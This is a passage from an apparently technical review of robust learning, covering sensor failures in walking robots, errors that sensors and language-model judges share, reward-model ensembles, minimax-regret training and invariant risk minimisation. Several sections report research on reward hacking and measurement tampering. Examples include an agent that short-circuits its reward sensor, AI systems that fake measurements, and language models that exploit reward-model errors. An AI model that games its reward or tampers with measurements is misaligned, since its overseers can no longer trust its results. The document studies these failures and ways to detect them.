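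They suggest that a future controller could estimate its uncertainty explicitly and probe doubtful ground with a foot. *LoComposition* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot trained without terrain sensing learned to probe in a similar way, holding one leg far in front of its body to detect the ground by touch. The paper describes this gait as unsuitable for deployment.

Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Com*, built a controller for humanoid robots that judges its map by contact alone. It has two complete walking policies, one with a map and one without. Two further networks predict from recent proprioception how much reward each policy would earn. When the robot trips or misses a step, the predictions fall sharply and the controller switches to the policy without a map. In simulation, the robots had to cross gaps and hurdles and avoid obstacles:

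| Policy | Goals reached, clean map | Goals reached, fully corrupted map | Steps in collision, clean map | Steps in collision, fully corrupted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With map | 73.6% | 48.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Without map | 83.8% | 83.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Switching | 84.1% | 84.8% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| With map, trained on this corruption | – | 80.5% | – | 3.5% |

Switching reached about as many goals as never using the map, but with fewer collisions when the map was good. The policy trained on the corruption did better than switching at hurdles but worse at gaps, where a robot has very little time to recover from a missed step. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may fail if there is no foothold within reach.

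Robots cannot cross some ground without exteroception, however well they handle its absence. *CAP* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on stairs, a platform, a gap and a mixed course. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with a clear camera and in 19 of 20 with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five trials but failed all 15 on the other courses.

### Failures of a kind absent from training

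Ren and colleagues' switch doesn't use the map as input, so it needs no examples of corrupted maps, but it can't respond until a collision occurs. A gate that uses the camera image can close before the foot lands if it detects the failure, but a gate trained on simulated failures may not detect new kinds.

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a gate fails to detect corrupted images from a four-legged robot's depth camera. During training, they sometimes blocked the whole image, added random noise or covered parts of it with rectangles. Unlike the ANYmal gate, theirs was trained with labels marking when the image was corrupted. It also closes completely, so no visual information reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. In simulation, the gate missed 3.1 per cent of corrupted moments when the corruption was of a kind used in training. It missed 24 per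 cent when the corruption was stripes and reflection-like ellipses, which were not used in training.

The gate's underlying score generalized to the new corruptions better than its yes-or-no decision did. The score still ranked images with these corruptions below clean images almost perfectly, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them, but with more false alarms. A designer who had tested only the three familiar corruptions would have had little reason to tighten the threshold.

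On the real robot, Wang and colleagues tried six kinds of image corruption at three speeds, on flat ground and on stairs. Three were similar to the corruptions used in training (covering the camera, blanking the image and adding noise), and they caused no failures in 90 trials. The other three, a bright torch, a waving mirror and motion blur, caused seven failures in another 90 trials, all on stairs and five of them from blur. The blur mixed each image with earlier ones, so the robot probably received plausible but outdated images of the terrain. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the gate stayed open in those trials, so the failures could have another cause.

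Robots can also learn to cope with sensor failures that were not simulated in training. In *KiVi*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with ordinary sensor noise and camera shake, but without blocked cameras or tall grass. They kept the network's estimate of the body's motion separate from vision, so bad images could not distort it. The robot succeeded in all five trials in tall grass and all five with its camera blocked. A version that mixed visual and body-motion input succeeded in three of the grass trials and none of the blocked-camera trials.

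With five trials each, the difference in grass could easily be due to chance, but the difference with a blocked camera is unlikely to be. Separation alone was not enough, since a version without memory also failed every blocked-camera trial. The result is still evidence that a network's structure can help with failures its designers did not simulate. Li and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on proprioception because that signal is less noisy. That preference would be harmful in a task where the less noisy sensor failed.

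### Discarding an image or repairing it

Closing a gate completely also discards any useful information left in a partly corrupted image. *CAP* instead trains a network to reconstruct the clean depth image from the corrupted one, and always gives the policy both the reconstruction and proprioception. In simulation with heavy corruption, it succeeded in 97.9 per cent of runs, compared with 20.1 per cent for a version that switched between the two inputs.

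Most of that gap came from training, since the switching version had seen only slight noise. Another switching version, trained on the same corruption, had a success rate of 86.3 per cent under heavy corruption, compared with 97.6 per cent for the original method in the same test. With its best threshold, this version relied on proprioception alone less than 1 per cent of the time.

Reconstruction is also risky because it can fill gaps with what was common in training. When the robot climbed stairs with its camera covered and then reached flat ground, its network could keep predicting stairs, which made the robot take unnecessarily high steps. *CAP* warns that the reconstruction may become unreliable if the error in the scene's geometry is large enough, for example because the camera has shifted on its mount.

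### Withholding a sensor during training

A simpler method is to remove sensor readings at random during training, so that the agent can't depend on any one sensor. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, did this with a simulated racing car that had position data, laser scans and a camera. The car received a random choice of one, two or all three sensors. When the researchers later added noise, its score fell by 9.8 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for a system that chose between three single-sensor policies and had trained only with perfect sensors. Removing readings during training slightly lowered the car's final score when every sensor worked.

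Their method scales up the remaining readings to make up for the missing ones. For a target worth 1, ordinary training fixes only the sum of Rob's two sensor weights, $a + b = 1$. When one sensor is missing, the other's reading doubles, so training also requires $2a = 1$ and $2b = 1$. Withholding sensors therefore sets each weight to one half, even if one sensor is much less reliable in deployment, so the disputed cell is still worth 0.5.

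A blank image is easy to recognise, but snow produces misleading heights that look ordinary. Withholding a sensor teaches an agent to act without it, and corrupting the readings can teach the agent to recognise when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues used both methods. They withheld the teacher's terrain map in 40 per cent of cases on easier ground, then trained the student on corrupted images. When they never withheld the map from the teacher, the final robot failed every simulated trial with strong corruption, which suggests that a gate is of little use to a robot that has never learned to walk without the map. When they withheld the map but removed the gate, the success rate was between 73 and 96 per cent, depending on the terrain, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for the full method.

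A blind teacher is useful partly because of how the student learns. A student trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the actions its teacher would take in situations the student can't tell apart. Suppose a teacher with a map lifts its foot 5 cm on flat ground and 25 cm before a 20 cm step, and the two situations are equally likely. A student without a map learns to lift its foot 15 cm, which wastes effort on flat ground and is too low to clear the step. A teacher that has also trained without a map can demonstrate a gait that works on both.

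Carelessly withholding inputs during training can harm a robot's performance. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zip, using camera images, a written instruction and the currents in its motors as inputs. With all inputs working, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials after ordinary training, but in only four after training that withheld inputs at random. It succeeded in 15 when training instead withheld whichever input the network was relying on most, usually vision.

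The researchers then removed the images at random in a tenth of the robot's planning steps. Success fell to two in 30 after ordinary training but stayed at 15 in 30 after training with targeted withholding. They did not run this test after training with random withholding. The targeted version also had an extra training term that spread the network's reliance across its inputs, so the choice of which input to withhold may not explain the whole difference.

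## Errors that all sensors or reward models share

The walking robots in the last section learned to discount a camera or map when it conflicted with what they sensed through their legs. If both sources are wrong in the same way, as when both of Rob's sensors classify a lava cell as the target, the agent has no conflict to detect.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose that a robot has three sensors, each wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in $0.01^3$ of cases, or once in a million. Now add an event that makes all of them wrong at once 0.1 per cent of the time, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a kind of ground absent from all their training data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the event has probability $c$ and each sensor otherwise fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ sensors are wrong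 is

$$c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

| Sensors | All wrong, independent errors only | All wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With three sensors, almost every joint failure comes from the shared cause, so adding or improving sensors hardly helps. The shared cause is also easy to miss in testing. It raises each sensor's error rate only from 1 to about 1.1 per cent, and a test of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of never including it.

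Language models that judge text share errors far more often than this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

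Kohli also estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6.

Checking sensors in pairs can miss a common cause. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time and every pair is independent, so any two are both wrong once in 10,000 cases. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from never to once in 10,000 cases, and the upper figure is a hundred times the rate under full independence. Chen (2026) proves the general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and tests 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times the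 rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The count is small, and any mistakes in the answer key would add to it.

### Agents that seek out the errors

The rates above apply to an agent that meets situations at random. An agent that maximises its measured reward looks for the situations with the best readings, which may be the ones where all the sensors are wrong.

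For example, suppose that in one state out of a thousand every sensor reports a perfect result, better than any accurate reading. An agent that examines $n$ random states and picks the one with the best readings will pick one of these false results with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. That is 0.1 per cent for one state, 10 per cent for a hundred and 63 per cent for a thousand. If such states were one in a million, the probability after examining a thousand would be only 0.1 per cent. A shared cause of error that seems tolerable in random tests can therefore dominate the behaviour of an agent that searches widely.

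Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a theory of this problem. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is an imagined house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. They write the true reward of a state $s$ as $\dot{R}(s)$ and the observed reward as

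$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ describes the corruption in that state. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. In a sound state, it changes nothing.

If reward corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world has a counterpart in which every state's true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and a higher true reward in one means a lower true reward in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst regret possible.

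Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that favour the agent. Some states are known to be safe, and at most $q$ of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true reward are plentiful. Even so, they construct cases in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret per step of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|}$$

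With 100 risky states this is 0.99, when the maximum reward is 1 and only two states are corrupt.

An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, much as Rob treats Alice's proxy, can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it settles on the state whose observed reward is the strongest evidence of a high true reward. But that state is corrupt in some world consistent with everything the agent has observed. This worst-case result doesn't estimate how common such worlds are.

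### Outside observations and random choice

The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets a second reading that could show that a false one is wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove that, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. If at most one state is corrupt, three viewpoints are enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward. The house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

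By the same reasoning, three sensors that all short-circuit in the shower count as one viewpoint. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes, but a person who misjudges showers gives the same wrong answer in every room. The authors say that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

An agent without outside observations can reduce the risk by optimising less hard. In quantilisation, it picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. For example, if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968, then under the assumptions above at least 3.2 per cent of states qualify, and at most about one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent then gets a true reward of at least 0.968 with probability at least 0.968, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. This protection depends on corrupt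 states being rare among those with high observed rewards, and it weakens if the agent has many ways to falsify its readings.

### Measurement tampering

An agent can itself cause the errors that its sensors share. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of a good result. The paper introduces four text datasets for testing ways to detect it.

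In one dataset, short Python programs describe a protector, a robber and a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs, the robber takes the diamond but a hard rock remains, and altered code reports the right shine and description. All three measurements are then positive although the diamond is gone, a result called a fake positive.

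Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they may not. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, and 10 per cent of the untrusted ones are fake positives, which are not labelled as such. To build a detector, the researchers start with a language model trained to predict the measurements and try to extract from it whether the diamond is really there. They score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

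One of their methods uses cases in which the measurements conflict, on the theory that failed tampering leaves traces similar to those of successful tampering. It did best on a set of stories about AI systems with profit targets, some of which plan to deceive the auditor, but was still far worse than a detector trained on the true answers. Four methods, including this one, beat simple baselines on the vault programs. On a third dataset, about properties of edited text, the method beat the baselines but again did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers.

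No method beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. One program there is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, because each test adds a number to itself. Nobody tampered with the tests, but they share this flaw, so neither detects the bug.

The third and fourth datasets lack strong traces of failed tampering, which may be why the methods did worse on them. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves and did not train any agent to evade the detectors. Such an agent would probably be harder to catch.

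Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much shared error they could detect from contradictions in models' answers. They asked 15 language models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Training a model to be consistent therefore makes its remaining errors harder to find this way.

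Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On the same kind of ranking score, it reached 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, so the detector is itself vulnerable to distribution shift.

### Ensembles of reward models

When developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, it can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ cautiously. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested taking the minimum, and subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean:

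$$\min_i R_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

Suppose that five reward models all give a sound answer a score of 2. Four of them give a bad answer a score of 1, and the fifth wrongly gives it 9. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2.6, but both cautious rules reject it because its minimum is 1 and its penalised score, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is about −2.5. If all five models wrongly give the bad answer 9, the variance is zero and every rule selects it.

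Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training data and to score the results. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final score over single reward models by about 30 per cent, or about 75 per cent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules made the language model exploit errors less, but preventing this also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

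Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained their reward models on real human preferences, found a smaller benefit. They compared two kinds of ensemble, each made of five reward models. In the first, the models differed only in the random seed for the final training. In the second, they also differed in the seed for the initial training on general text. When the researchers used the largest reward models to pick among candidate summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the first kind of ensemble and 90 per cent with the second.

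Even the more varied ensembles had weaknesses that training exploited. Lists came to appear in about 50 per cent of a dialogue model's answers, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward. Under another, which scored factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers' main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it could share these errors. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on that data showed more exploitation.

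### Why the members share mistakes

Changing the random seed varies only what the training data leave undetermined, so if the data favour a mistake, every member of the ensemble learns it. For example, the human raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training against the reward models greatly amplified that preference. Some ensembles also share most of their network. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* were small output layers on one frozen network, so none could use information that the network had discarded.

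The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common in the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models score borderline answers differently but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers far from their training data, and optimisation moves the language model towards such answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot expose such errors. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models has a shared error $c$ and an independent error $u_j$ of its own. Then

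$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

If each model's error is the sum of a shared error $c$ and an independent error $u$, with $\text{Var}(c) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(u) = 4$, the variance of the mean error is 5 with one model, 1.8 with five and 1.04 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1. The shared error doesn't affect how much the models disagree. High scores could mean that an answer is good or that every model overrates it by the same amount, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

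*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with further training it fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising.

### Making the members differ

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much there is to gain from models that err differently. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

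$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20 per cent, lowering the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the more varied pair has error rates of 23 per cent, the gain disappears. In the experiments, with one way of reading the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

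*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not prevent shared errors either. Still, Chen found that a varied group of models did better than a more uniform group of the same quality.

Another approach is to train each member on different data. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) does this with language models that vote on answers, giving each a separate part of the data so that their errors differ. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) does it with reward models for a recommendation system and subtracts a small penalty for disagreement, but notes that bias shared by all the members remains. Its experiments do not isolate the effect of the penalty. Splitting the data also leaves less for each member. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed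 worse. Separate data from the same raters would still contain those raters' common biases.

Afrin and Shihab tested five combining rules, including the plain mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, on 120 mathematics problems. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem. The rules picked a correct answer for 9 to 11 per cent of the problems, and none was clearly better than the mean. These rates were low partly because the answer generator was right only 3 per cent of the time. They also tried to put a limit on the judges' shared error by comparing the judges' scores with the known answers, but with only 80 problems the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

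## Choosing training environments that separate the goal from its proxies

Combining several reward models or sensors cannot remove an error that all of them share. A designer can act earlier by including training situations where the goal and its proxy call for different actions, so that following the proxy earns the agent less reward. In the linear two-sensor example, one such situation was enough to determine the weights. An agent that learns by trial and error has to encounter these situations often enough for them to change what it learns.

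### Random variation

The standard way to train for varied conditions is domain randomisation, which draws each training situation at random from a fixed distribution. The corrupted maps used to train walking robots are one example. Random variation separates the goal from a proxy if it makes the two differ often enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents stopped ignoring the coin when it was somewhere other than the far end in 2 per cent of the training levels.

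If too few training mazes separate the proxy from the intended reward, they may have no effect. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the mazes separate the two, that the reward in each maze runs from 0 to 1, and that an agent passes training if its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent that always follows the proxy does perfectly in 99.9 per cent of the mazes and at worst earns nothing in the others. Its average reward is therefore at most 0.001 below the best possible, so it passes. If every maze in deployment separates the two, the same agent may earn nothing.

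### Minimax regret and its two theorems

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this argument and study an alternative. They call a complete situation, such as one maze layout, a level $\theta$. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns there on average under the intended reward $R$. Its regret is

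$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-separating if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-separating if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the optimum under $R$. $C$-separating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$ and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment distribution $\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}$. All other levels are non-separating.

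The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Write $V^*(\Lambda)$ for the best possible average over a distribution $\Lambda$, with total rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall that training tolerates. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}}) \geq V^*(\Lambda^{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < V^*(\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

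The theorem shows that such a policy would pass, but whether training finds it depends on the features and the agent's training history, as in the mazes of Brown and Young.

The second theorem concerns policies chosen for their worst level instead of their average:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) \geq V^*(\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

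for every deployment distribution over the same levels. The proof is short. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore also on average. In the maze example, the proxy-following agent may have a regret of 1 in a separating maze, a hundred times the tolerance, and the rarity of such mazes doesn't matter.

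Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible distribution must satisfy the minimax-regret condition. But an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is much stricter in the second theorem than in the first. A policy can come within 0.01 of the best average while failing completely in one level out of a hundred, whereas the minimax condition allows no such failures. The theorem guarantees a good result if training meets this condition, but it doesn't establish whether training can meet it.

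Regret also works better here than raw reward. An adversary that looks for the levels where the agent gets the least reward will choose unsolvable mazes. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 per cent of the stored mazes for most training distributions, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret does not favour it.

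### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In the main experiment, a simulated mouse earns +1 for reaching cheese in a maze of 13 by 13 cells. In non-separating mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works as a proxy, while in separating mazes the cheese can be anywhere. The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from zero to 10 per cent, added a baseline of 100 per cent, and tested the trained agents on separating mazes.

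They used two other tasks. In one, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The other is a version of the keys-and-chests game in which training levels usually have three keys and ten chests, and separating levels have ten keys and three chests.

They compared domain randomisation with two methods that approximate the minimax-regret objective. Both methods use a second program, the adversary, which keeps a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. The replay method, PLR⊥, alternates between scoring randomly drawn levels and training the agent on stored ones. The editing method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting place, and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a separating maze but could not turn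 an ordinary maze into a separating one.

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. A practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact value with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

| Training method | Regret estimate | Result in separating levels |
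|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | Followed the proxy until separating levels reached about 10% (corner, keys) or 1% (dish) |
| Replay | practical | Succeeded at 1% in the corner task, but was the least robust regret-based method overall |
| Replay | exact | Succeeded at 1% in the corner task |
| Replay with editing | practical | Succeeded at 1% in the corner task, but did worse than domain randomisation with keys and chests |
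| Replay with editing | exact | Robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001% |

The agents that did badly had mostly kept their skill. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in mazes that separated the goal from its proxy, they still reached the proxy, which was the corner or the dish. Regret-based training helped because the adversary usually picked these separating mazes far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution.

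The comparison gave each method the same number of training steps, although scoring levels roughly doubled the running time in the two cheese tasks. Extra time would not have closed the gap. In the dish task, the researchers extended domain randomisation from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. The agent gradually stopped following the proxy when 0.1 per cent of mazes separated it from the goal, but when fewer mazes did, the agent still did worse than most regret-based agents had after 200 million steps.

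The proxy's prominence in the agent's input also matters. The dish appeared in six input channels and the cheese in one. When each had one channel, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when only a small share of mazes separated the two. Adding channels for the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

### Where regret-based training still failed

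The adversary can amplify separating levels only if it finds some, so when none appeared, neither method could prevent the agent from learning the proxy. A variant of the editing method that could move the cheese to a random cell solved this problem even when the original training distribution contained no separating mazes, but the person who wrote that edit had, in effect, supplied them.

In the keys-and-chests task, the practical estimate of regret misled the adversary. High rewards are hard to earn by chance when chests are rare, so the best reward the agent had earned was probably well below the best possible. Measured against that reward, the agent's poor performance in levels that separate the goal from its proxies looked almost acceptable. This affected the editing method most, apparently because it had more freedom to act on the faulty estimates.

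Some agents did well on average even though their training had not worked for certain positions of the cheese. The researchers found these positions by testing agents from the corner task on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. An average over random test mazes can hide such failures.

Another problem arises when the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose Rob's sensor 1 reports a target on the left and sensor 2 reports one on the right, but only one report is true and he has time to visit only one place. No policy does well in both cases, and the best he can guarantee is a regret of one half, by choosing at random. Once he does this, the adversary can't find a level with higher regret, so it keeps choosing these two. Rob could then have a regret of almost one half in ordinary mazes, where he could do better, and training would not correct it.

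The theorem for such cases is weaker because it adds to $\varepsilon$ the gap between the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve and the smallest regret achievable in deployment. In this example, the gap is one half if deployment contains only ordinary mazes. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed in experiments that learning does stall in this way. It proposes a stricter objective that keeps the worst-case bound but continues to improve the agent in other levels.

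### The reward must be right in the separating situation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent in levels that separate the goal from the proxy once the adversary has found them, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. The designer does not need to know the proxy or which levels separate it from the goal.

A simulator makes the first assumption realistic for many tasks. Alice could easily simulate disagreement between Rob's sensors by corrupting one of them, and she could still read the target's true location from the simulator. For lava, the simulator must contain lava or something like it, and the guarantee covers only the levels the simulator can generate.

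The second assumption fails for lava that nobody thought to penalise. Take the earlier map, where each step costs 1, the short route crosses lava in 5 steps and the detour takes 8. Suppose that the simulator includes lava but the written reward gives it a weight of 0, while Alice's intended weight is −10. Rob's regret on each route is then:

| Route | Regret under the written reward | Regret under the intended reward |
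|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 0 | 7 |
| Detour | 3 | 0 |

If Rob drives through the lava, the adversary detects no regret. If he cautiously drives around it, the adversary detects a regret of 3 and gives him more maps with lava until he learns to cross it. This training therefore teaches the written reward more thoroughly, including its mistakes, and can remove caution the agent happened to have.

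Simulating the effects of lava would help if they change something the reward already measures. If simulated lava destroys Rob, he never reaches the target, so crossing has high regret even though the reward has no term for lava. Simulation wouldn't help with harm that leaves him able to finish, such as crushing a flower bed. Citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases, and they leave the problem to future work.

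### Learning what stays constant across environments

Another approach compares several training environments and relies only on features that predict the outcome in the same way in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures, so a classifier can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90 per cent in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable clue. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence.

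Formally, let $\Phi$ be a representation of the input, $w$ a classifier that uses it, and $L^e$ the average error in environment $e$. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e L^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} L^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

The condition says that no single environment would prefer a different classifier on top of the same representation. It is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and adds a penalty:

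$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e \left[\,L^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The penalty for an environment is zero when slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the error there. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance and less on training accuracy.

In a small example from the same paper, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect of $Y$ is $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ gives a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$, so ordinary training relies on $X_2$. But the best multiplier for $X_2$ is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, so no non-zero multiple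 of $X_2$ avoids the penalty in both. The best multiplier for $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRM therefore predicts from $X_1$, which is less accurate but stable and still works if something later disturbs $X_2$.

The method relies on differences between environments, so it can't determine the weights of two sensors if they agree in every environment, or the weight of lava if no environment contains it.

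Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The digit predicted the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. The colour predicted it correctly 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. One trained with IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test, not far below the 73 per cent test accuracy of a network trained on uncoloured images.

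### The evidence against invariant learning

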